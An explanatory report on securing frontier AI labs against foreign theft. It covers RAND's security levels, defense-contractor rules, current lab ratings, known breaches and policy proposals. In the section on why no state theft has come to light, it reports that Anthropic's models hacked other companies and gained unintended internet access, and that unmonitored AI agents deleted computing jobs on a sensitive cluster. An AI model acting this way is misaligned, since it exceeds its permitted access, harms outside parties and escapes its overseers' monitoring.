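# Whether frontier AI companies should be secured like defense contractors

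## What there is to steal, and what defense contractors must do to protect their secrets

A frontier AI company, or lab, is a firm that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence models of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and most firms at the very front are American. Foreign intelligence services want what these firms hold. Since 2023, researchers, officials and some people inside the labs have argued over whether the US government should make the labs protect it, as it makes missile and submarine builders protect military secrets.

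The usual shorthand, treating the labs "like defense contractors," is imprecise because a contractor follows several sets of rules at once, for different kinds of information. Nearly all of these rules protect government secrets, whereas a lab owns its most valuable secrets.

### What a lab holds

The main thing to steal is a model's weights. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. The weights are the final values of those numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the policy research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Those models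 are old now, but a thief still avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. Apart from computing power, the thief needs the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network, and might be able to infer it from the weights.

Stolen model weights are easier to use than stolen blueprints. A state that steals the drawings for a jet engine still has to find the alloys, build the tooling and train the machinists, and it may spend years on an engine that never runs well. A thief who steals weights and has enough of the right chips can have a working model almost at once. The lab may not learn of the theft for a long time, because it still has its own copy and its product works as before. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups stay active for years before anyone discovers them. The lab also cannot get the stolen copy back. At least one of the most capable models of its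 time, and arguably two, had already leaked irretrievably by 2024.

A stolen model is also easier to misuse. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they can watch how customers use them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a thief can remove the safety training, and that the lab then has no say over who uses the model or for what. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who work on defenses against the most capable states.

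A stolen copy of a model has limited value. It becomes outdated as the lab trains successors, and serving it to millions of users takes a great many chips. Some companies also publish their weights for anyone to download, so those weights don't need to be protected from theft.

The know-how behind the next model does not age in the same way, and it is harder to lock up. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines training methods and design tricks as a separate target. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance, a nearly threefold gain each year. A state that steals such methods can get more from the chips it already has. A lab can keep weights, which are large files, on a few guarded machines, but methods are spread across code, documents,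 chat messages and researchers' memories. They can leak through a dinner conversation or a screen that faces a window, and Thiergart remarked that some are only a couple of lines of code.

Labs also hold unreleased models and customer data, which get less attention. A lab tests a finished model, and often uses it internally, before selling access to it, so at any moment the lab's best weights may belong to a model that outsiders cannot yet use. An unreleased model is the better target for an intelligence service, which can already use the released one by buying a subscription. The customer data includes the questions people type, the files they upload and the source code that companies submit for repair. A state might want this data even if it had no interest in AI.

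### RAND's five security levels

Most of the debate uses terms from RAND's 2024 study, led by Sella Nevo. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to bribery, planted job candidates and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes by money, skill and patience, then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should stop. Each level has a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures a lab would need, and includes everything in the levels below it.

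| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Sample controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who spray untargeted attacks at everyone | Multifactor login; a log of access to sensitive files; basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Storage of weights on servers only, never on laptops; hardware security keys; compulsory outside reviews |
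| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, and the lab's own disgruntled employees | Interfaces that let staff use the weights with less risk of copying; an insider-threat program; sweeps for unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors; occasional integrity tests of employees |
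| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network for stored weights; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers of security |

A lab can reach SL3 with ordinary corporate security, meaning good software and good habits. At SL4 it has to assume that a state knows of software flaws nobody else has found, so the critical protections have to be in hardware. One such protection is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machine that holds the weights. Frontier weights fill terabytes, and at one megabyte a second a single terabyte takes more than eleven days to send, which gives somebody time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

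The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Their opinions ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would already stop everyone to the view that no system could ever present much of an obstacle to a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that only a few dozen people at most should have authority to access the weights, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. The definitions of the levels are therefore more settled than the lists of controls for each level. RAND offered the lists as guidance for security teams, not as a compliance standard. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, now in its first revision, is an attempt to turn the top level into such a standard.

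RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could achieve SL5 yet. Some of the equipment did not exist, and a lab would probably need help from national security agencies to reach that level. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most labs were around SL2 or SL3.

The scale covers only the protection of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel five-level scale for training methods, and a lab may reasonably be at different levels on the two. The central safeguard in their scale is compartmentalization, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people ever hold all of it. This disrupts daily work more than guarding a server does, because the asset consists partly of what colleagues tell each other.

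### The rules for classified work

Defense contractors that handle classified information belong to the National Industrial Security Program, which covers any company, university or other outside body that a federal executive agency gives access to classified material. The program's rulebook, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), has the force of federal regulation and appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Five agencies, including the Department of Defense, oversee contractors under the manual.

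A company first needs a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that the company, as a legal entity, may have access to classified information. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the part of the manual on these clearances, a company cannot apply for its own. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the government must have a real need for the company to have access. The company must be organized under American law, be located on American territory and have a record of honest dealing. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who runs its insider-threat program also need clearances. The company may not use its facility clearance in advertising. The government can revoke the clearance if the company cannot or will not protect the classified information it holds, and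 can end it once the company no longer needs access.

Each employee who needs access must have their own clearance. They have to pass a government background investigation, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information. The investigation starts with a long questionnaire and may include interviews and, at some agencies, a polygraph. Checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance. Companies may request only as many clearances as the work requires, and the manual forbids them to build up a reserve of cleared staff.

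People who are not US citizens generally cannot get access to classified information. In rare cases, the government can grant a limited authorization to a non-citizen who has unusual skills that a contract urgently needs, if no suitable citizen is readily available. That authorization does not cover Top Secret or intelligence information.

The program also covers foreign ownership, control or influence, the official term for power over a company that a foreign interest could use to get at classified information or disrupt classified work. The remedies get stricter as the foreign stake grows. If a foreign shareholder has a small stake and no seat on the board, a board resolution that excludes it from classified matters may be enough. A foreign owner with control may have to accept an agreement that denies it a majority on the board, or transfer its voting rights to cleared American citizens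 whom the government has approved. Foreign loans and income can also be a source of influence, so the government may want a company to change those loans or reduce that income.

The overseeing agency inspects each contractor's security program at intervals it sets according to risk. It usually gives notice but doesn't have to, and it may inspect all areas and containers under the contractor's control. The contractor also inspects itself at least once a year, and its senior manager certifies the result in writing. It must report any actual or possible espionage to the FBI, and tell the overseeing agency when someone makes a suspicious approach to a cleared employee.

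The best-known type of secure facility is the SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility. It is a room, floor or building that the government has accredited for handling sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence material that a Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to. People leave their phones outside and work on computers with no connection to the ordinary internet. The Director of National Intelligence sets the rules for this kind of information. Other classified material can be kept in an approved vault or in what the manual calls a closed area. The government approves a company's storage separately from the company itself, so a company can hold a facility clearance without being approved to store classified material.

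### The rules for sensitive unclassified data

Much of the information that defense suppliers handle, such as engineering drawings, test data and specifications, is sensitive but not classified. The government calls this controlled unclassified information (CUI). The Pentagon protects it through a contract clause, 252.204-7012 in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's purchasing rules.

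The clause, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting (2024)*, applies to any contractor computer system that stores, processes or transmits the protected information. The contractor must implement NIST SP 800-171, a catalog of security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on those systems. If hackers get in, the contractor must report the breach to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it, preserve images of the affected machines for at least 90 days, and give investigators access to more equipment if they ask. It must also include the clause in any subcontract that involves the protected information.

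ND-ISAC, a body through which defense firms share information on threats, explains in *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* that the clause goes into every contract except those solely for commercial off-the-shelf items. This exception matters for software companies because a lab that sold the Pentagon exactly the product it sells to everyone else might never be subject to the clause.

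The Pentagon established the tiered Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to check that contractors do what they have promised. Level 2 follows NIST SP 800-171 (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*), and Level 3 is the expert tier. In the first phase, contractors at Levels 1 and 2 assess themselves. The second phase would have required many of them to use independent assessors from November 10, 2026 (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*).

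In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended that second phase and set up a task force to review the whole program, after government research suggested that the requirement would drive many firms out of defense work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). For now the department relies on self-assessments and government-led evaluations, SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported. By late October the task force had got as far as outlining short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). If the labs were put under CMMC today, they would therefore be joining a program whose independent inspections are suspended.

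### Whose secrets the rules protect

The DFARS clause applies only to companies that sign a defense contract, and it requires them to protect only the systems that hold that contract's information. CMMC works in much the same way, as a condition for winning certain contracts. A facility clearance applies to the company itself and extends to its board and shareholders, but a company can get one only when government work requires classified access, and it can lose the clearance when that work ends. Personnel clearances, which are granted to individuals, and SCIF accreditations, which are granted to places, depend on the same kind of government need.

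By default, these rules do not cover the weights of a commercial model. The definition of CUI in the eCFR manual excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that it neither received from the government nor created on the government's behalf. Classified information is only what the government has formally classified, which does not include a lab's commercial model. A version that a lab builds for a military customer, with military data, may well fall under the rules. But a lab could hold a facility clearance, pass every inspection, and still keep its flagship model on a network that the rules do not govern. Giving labs more defense contracts would not, on its own, secure the weights, which foreign states most want.

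RAND's scale helps show how strong the rules are, as distinct from how far they reach. It places NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3 at SL3, and the government's High standard for cloud services (FedRAMP High) at SL4. RAND calls for protection equal to that of Top Secret and compartmented intelligence only at SL5. Each of these is one of many measures RAND lists. A lab that fully met the DFARS clause would have covered only one of the measures it needs to stop criminals and disloyal employees, and it would still be two levels short of stopping a determined state. People who want contractor-grade security against the best foreign hackers need the rules for classified work, with their clearances, isolated networks and limits on foreigners. Even those rules have sometimes failed, and RAND's examples of severe breaches include several at US intelligence agencies.

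### Rules, help or control

People who want the labs to be like defense contractors may mean any of three arrangements, each with different costs and a different legal basis.

Some people who propose securing AI companies like defense contractors mean that the government would set security requirements, check compliance and punish failure. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong form of this and a weaker one. In the strong form, Congress passes a law that covers every developer of high-risk models, with in-person inspections, government hackers who test the defenses, escalating penalties and the power to suspend operations. In the weaker form, only companies that want to sell to federal agencies have to comply. The weaker form is much closer to how contractor rules work now, because a company can always turn the business down.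 Mitch and colleagues expect the strong form to provide the most security and place the greatest burden on industry.

Others mean that the government should offer labs threat intelligence, staff vetting and expert testing, which the labs would remain free to refuse. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems with the methods a hostile state would use, from undisclosed software flaws to physical intrusion. Commercial testers cannot match such exercises. Nevo also wants faster clearances for key staff, because an agency that learns of a plot against a lab may be unable to describe it to anyone there who lacks a clearance. Established contractors avoid this problem because they are already in the classified system. A second route to classified information is a Department of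 Homeland Security program that shares it with designated critical infrastructure and has its own clearance provisions.

Control goes further than either, because the government owns the place where the work happens or decides what work happens there. Part of Nevo's plan comes close to this. The government would own SL5 data centers and run them in partnership with companies, on the model of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Only vetted people with a role in running the site could enter. Owning the site would not by itself let the government decide which models a lab trains or whom it sells to, but the government would have strong influence over both if no other site were secure enough. With an ordinary defense contractor, the government directs the classified work it pays for, and the company controls the rest of its business.

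One person can favor one of these and reject another. Thiergart considers American clearance procedures too slow for the labs and strict compartments too damaging to their research, which is an argument against applying the contractor rules unchanged. In the same talk, Thiergart calls for public funding and for intelligence agencies to test the labs' defenses. Nevo's plan combines help with some control, and leaves open whether the government should require the labs to use any of it, pay them to do so, or let them choose.

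## How well the companies are protected today

Whether the labs need rules, help or control from the government depends first on how far their current defenses fall short. In the latest public estimate, the *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026, that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level on RAND's scale that should stop criminal groups but not states.

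### The December 2026 ratings

The newspaper attributed the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two former officials spoke on the record. Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3." Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between the risks the labs describe and the money they spend on security, and said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (quoted from the same story in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

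Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Accounts of RAND's part differ. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND only with writing the standards that the reviewers used. The objection has some force whoever made the assessments, because outsiders can interview former employees and probe internet-facing systems, but they can't check whether a rule that two people must approve access to the weights is enforced on every server. Their ratings could be too low if the lab has controls it never published, or too high if the published controls have gaps.

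The new ratings are close to the SL2 or SL3 that Thiergart estimated for most labs in May 2025. Thiergart thought a few advanced labs might have started on SL4 measures and others were much further behind. Some researchers still had weights on their own laptops, which is not allowed at SL2 on RAND's scale. The two estimates come from different people and methods, so they can't establish a trend. If both are roughly right, though, the leading labs have moved up about one level at most in a year and a half.

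The models and discoveries that the labs have to protect have changed faster. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest model at the time. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). On December 2 the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects communications and finance. As Faisal notes, a state that stole such a discovery could use it on the encrypted Western data that adversaries already collect in the hope of reading it later.

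### The attackers Anthropic leaves out of scope

Anthropic disputed how the reviewers worked, but it had already published much the same conclusion about itself in its August 2026 risk report, which has an appendix on the security of its model weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a detailed commentary on a cybersecurity blog, describes the protections covered in that appendix. They belong to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that Anthropic applies to models that could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic designed the protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine software flaws that nobody else has found, and said that no frontier developer, itself included, can stop those attackers at present.

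ASL-3 used to cover slightly more insiders. Until May 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out which safeguards its models need, explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic then extended the exclusion to every sophisticated insider, including one who acts alone, a change that Anthropic (2026) describes as a minor revision. Because SL3 covers disgruntled employees, a lab could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall slightly short of SL3, which would fit the reviewers' "just below."

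Within that scope the defenses are substantial. In Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company counted more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without a state behind them. The August report lists ten, among them:

- approval by two people before anyone can access the weights
- limits on how fast data can leave the network
- a list of approved programs, with everything else blocked from running
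- re-authentication every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts
- central monitoring that looks for unusual behavior

Limits on outgoing data resemble one of RAND's SL4 measures, so a lab can meet part of a higher level without reaching it. It is harder to judge how well the ten controls work, because Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of them and did not identify which six. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with oversight powers at the company, may ask for an outside review of a risk report but did not do so for this one (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

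Some critics doubt that Anthropic meets even its own narrower standard. It runs its models in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose employees control the machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights can be no safer than the company that hosts them. Anthropic has promised to withstand corporate espionage, the argument goes, so it must also withstand a spying team inside one of its hosts, and it probably could not. In reply, Anthropic's side accepts that the standard covers a partner's employees who can touch the machines but have no authority to see the weights, and says the company is highly protected against them. Outsiders cannot settle this because it depends on contracts and technical controls that neither side publishes. But a rule covering only the lab's own offices and networks would miss some of the places where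 its weights are kept.

Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It is adding computing power from several providers, some with less developed security than others, which gives attackers more places to attack. Its models are improving faster than its defenses. It also accuses the Chinese labs Moonshot and DeepSeek of training rival models on its models' outputs. As it closes off this and other ways of getting at a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

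### What the other labs have said

No other leading lab has published as much about its security. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in November that it takes protection of its technology, data and people "seriously and as a matter of national importance," but the statement doesn't specify a security level or a type of attacker. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in 2025, ties recommended security levels to RAND's scale and raises them as models gain dangerous abilities. These levels are targets and don't show which level the company has reached. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI claims that its security is sufficient against a motivated non-state thief. Meta promises in its 2025 framework to guard its most dangerous models against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

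None of these is a claim that the company could keep out a determined state. They also give too little detail to rank the labs. The December ratings cover two companies, and applying them to the other three would be a guess. Google has defended itself against state hackers for many years and may well be ahead. Thiergart remarked that some labs were much further behind, which suggests that security at the weakest frontier lab could matter more than the average, since a thief needs only one good model.

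### Known thefts and break-ins

The best-documented case is an insider theft at Google. According to federal prosecutors, a software engineer named Linwei Ding began copying confidential files in May 2022. Ding pasted their contents into a notes app on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The original indictment, from March 2024, covered more than 500 files on the design of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Ding was meanwhile involved with two technology companies in China. Google detected a new upload in December 2023, then found the earlier ones in old network records. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding took no weights, but the case is a warning about monitoring. Google, which Thiergart says most people regard as a leader in security,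 missed the copying for more than a year.

Early in 2023, an outside hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer data had been stolen and they believed the hacker was a private individual. The public learned of the breach from the *New York Times* in July 2024.

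Two episodes from 2026 show how outsiders can get partway in. In April, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to the company's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, a powerful model that was not available to the public. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said the contractors had not reached any weights or customer data. In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting program, according to Rao (2026) in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, so this was a test rather than an attack. Such a break-in falls far short of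 copying the weights, which sit behind further barriers, but a state service with a large budget would have far more resources than three people with a commercial AI model.

States have targeted people and offices as well as networks. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a long *Financial Times* article, published on November 24, 2026, about espionage against big technology companies. The summary mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, a software company that supplies the US military. Protecting stored weights would not stop a bug from picking up the training methods that researchers discuss.

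### What the companies have added

The companies have put much of their recent security effort into hiring and controlling access to their offices. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent almost 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, sits on its board. The company has walled off parts of its offices with turnstiles and what the *Financial Times* called "tented spaces," and it separates visitors' meeting rooms from private ones. At Meta, the Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

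Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. It vets new employees strictly and has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. In the filing for its stock market listing in November, the company told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they join. In October 2024, Anthropic had already described plans for electronic sweeps of its offices and for fake model weights that would set off an alarm if an intruder touched them.

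These measures address the insider threat, a weakness the labs acknowledge in their own policies, but do less to protect the networks. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive information, and that these steps could slow model development.

Anthropic has begun to test isolated networks. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, the company said in May 2026 that early discussions had left it skeptical that such networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure how much they reduced productivity, and it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. It had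 not put the same effort into the physical security that an isolated network would need. By January 1, 2027, it hopes to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage. By July 1, 2027, it aims to achieve "a strong majority" of the improvements in a broad program to harden its internal systems. It says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

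### Why no state theft has come to light

There is no publicly known case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. This is less reassuring if such a theft would probably stay secret. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that someone had put the chance of a past theft at 30 percent. The lack of known cases should lower that estimate to about 4 percent if nine in ten such thefts would be public by now, but only to about 26 percent if two in ten would be.

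The lower figure for detection seems closer to the truth, given how long skilled intruders tend to stay hidden. The labs have also missed events that were much easier to detect than a theft. In August 2026 members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked other companies without its knowledge. thezvi writes that the models had gained unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that Anthropic noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. In another episode, AI agents that Anthropic was not monitoring were discovered because they deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster, whereas a thief could copy files without deleting anything. Anthropic may monitor access to its weights more closely than it monitored these AI systems, but these failures are a reason not to assume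 that it would notice a careful thief.

Even a detected theft might go unreported. OpenAI kept a 2023 breach from the public for more than a year, and an intelligence agency that learned of a theft might keep quiet to protect its source.

The lack of public reports of stolen frontier models makes it less likely that any are in wide commercial use, but it is weak evidence against secret use by a government. A company that openly sold a stolen model would run a real risk of exposure, because researchers could compare the model's answers with those of the original. An intelligence service that used the model only for its own hacking or analysis would run much less risk.

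Treating the silence as a sign that thefts have happened would be just as wrong. States may have found it easier to train on a model's outputs, recruit researchers or use models whose weights anyone can download, and some may have tried to steal weights and failed. The claim that the labs are exposed rests on comparing what state hackers can do with what the labs say they can stop. For Anthropic, the company's own account supports the claim. The public evidence for OpenAI is weaker, consisting of the disputed reviews, Rosen's judgment and a few break-ins that did not reach the weights. Inspectors with access to a lab's logs and internal tests could reduce the uncertainty much more than another outside rating would.

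## What has been proposed since 2023, and by whom

Anthropic published one of the first proposals for closing this gap, *Frontier Model Security*, in July 2023. It argued that frontier models need far stronger protection than other commercial technology because of their strategic value. It wanted every lab to adopt two-party control, under which no employee has standing access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access would ask a coworker, give a business reason and get in for a limited time. Labs would also follow published standards for secure software development, which make it possible to trace a running model back to the company that built it.

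Anthropic proposed that the government work with the labs as it does with banks and other critical infrastructure, and share information about attackers. It thought many of the measures could start as voluntary, and that the government might later require them through purchasing rules or regulation. Purchasing rules could come first. Many labs rent their computers from cloud companies that sell to federal agencies, so a condition in those companies' federal contracts would work much like an industry-wide rule. Anthropic was already putting the controls in place and said that labs without large resources could do so too. Such a rule would probably have added little to Anthropic's own burden while holding its rivals to the same standard.

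Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, went much further in a March 2024 action plan commissioned by the State Department. It proposed a new federal agency that would license the training of models above a set amount of computing power. It also suggested that Congress consider making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful models. Its main reasons were that others could turn such models into weapons and that their developers could lose control of them.

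### Secrets on a par with a bomber's

The comparison with military secrets reached a wide audience through *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. In one of them, "Lock Down the Labs," he wrote that the secrets behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, deserve the same protection as the blueprints of the B-21 bomber. He considered training methods the more urgent secrets to protect, because labs were already developing the methods that AGI would use. He wrote that keeping them secret could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power to the United States, a bigger advantage than it gains from limiting chip exports to China.

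Labs could take the first steps alone. Aschenbrenner points to trading firms such as Jane Street, where an employee could give away the company's whole advantage in an hour's conversation, and which nevertheless keep their secrets. Stopping a state that made the labs its top priority would take much more:

- data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases, including those that serve customers
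- researchers who work in SCIFs, with clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave
- several people's approval before anyone runs any code
- continual test attacks by the National Security Agency or a similar body

On this view, only the government can vet employees so intensively, threaten them with prison for leaks and draw on its intelligence agencies' knowledge of foreign spying. An unnamed security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably still steal the weights after a crash security program by the companies alone, and that getting the chance below 10 percent would take something close to a government project. This is one person's guess, but it fits RAND's view of what SL5 would take.

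The essay also predicted that the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and nothing public shows whether they did.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example supports a milder policy than the one he recommends. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. A German physicist then measured graphite incorrectly, had no published result to check against, and helped steer the German project toward heavy water, a choice Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. The example suggests that secrecy can help, but Fermi agreed to it voluntarily, before the Army took over the American work.

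### Deterrence, military-grade rules and a bargain

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and in the extreme by striking its data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They also propose that governments keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, which in practice means that labs must guard their model weights.

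This theory gives a reason not to make labs too secure, because deterrence of this kind depends on sabotage being fairly easy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile attack, which would risk nuclear escalation. A lab could in principle prevent the theft of its weights while leaving its power supply exposed to sabotage, but the isolated networks and guarded buildings of SL5 would make both theft and sabotage harder. Someone who relies on deterrence may therefore prefer a lab that can stop terrorists but not a rival state.

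In April 2025, Gladstone published a second report, on what it would take to secure a national superintelligence project. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) draws on its findings and describes attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000, as well as Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors and have no ready substitute. In one attack, hackers worked out the design of a small AI model using only the power its hardware drew.

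Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written books on the harms of government secrecy, argued for more secrecy around riskier AI models in an August 2025 article in *War on the Rocks*. He sorts models into tiers by traits such as how independently they can act, how well they plan and how useful they would be as weapons. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to run safety evaluations and publish information, while the state could enforce secrecy for the models' weights and newest methods. For high-risk models, the government would audit the data centers, clear the staff and classify both the models and the methods used to build them. The government would share the cost as a "strategic co-investment." Arnold argues that disclosure rules, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei was then proposing, do nothing to stop spies.

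Arnold and Aschenbrenner both quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who called lab security "the security equivalent of swiss cheese." He went on to say that China was downloading all American AI research every night, which he called "my own assumption." His remark is not independent evidence, and the labs' own statements about which attackers they can't stop are a better basis for either proposal.

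In the 2025 plan for a national sprint to SL5, Nevo proposes that the White House coordinate the work over two to three years. Defense researchers would develop ways to prove that software is free of certain flaws, and civilian agencies would map where AI hardware comes from. Before any full-scale SL5 data center, the government would build small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. These sites could house a model whose importance became clear only after training. Nevo's main argument is that, without this preparation, the country would need years to protect its AI from a hostile state if the need arose suddenly, whereas having the tools ready would not slow anyone down until someone decided to use them. The sprint would therefore not secure anything until a company or the government made that decision.

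*The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by two former Biden White House officials, proposes an exchange between the government and AI companies. The companies would remain mainly responsible for security, but the government would give them intelligence about foreign hacking attempts, help in vetting international recruits and advice on procedures, as it already does for the defense industrial base. In return, the companies would help the military and the intelligence agencies adopt AI. Only companies that work directly with the government on national security would have to meet standards like those for defense contractors.

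That condition would have reached all four companies the essay names as leaders, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, because the Pentagon had awarded contracts to each of them in July 2025. Buchanan and Collins don't say whether the standards would cover everything a supplier owns or only the information in the contract, as today's rules do. The narrower scope would have left out the weights of the commercial models. They disclose that Buchanan advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic.

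### The companies start asking for rules

Both companies in the December ratings moved toward binding rules in 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) promised tighter limits on access to model weights, closer monitoring of insiders and outside tests of the company's defenses, and asked the government to share threat intelligence faster. It also opposed restricting AI with strong hacking skills to a few approved partners. Wide access for trusted defenders would help hospitals and banks protect themselves, and would also benefit OpenAI, which sells access to such models.

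Two months later, in its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) called for legally required security programs. The rules would apply to a company that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a company would have to protect its whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, commission regular test attacks, and tell a government agency in broad terms what the testers found. It would have 15 days to report a theft of model weights.

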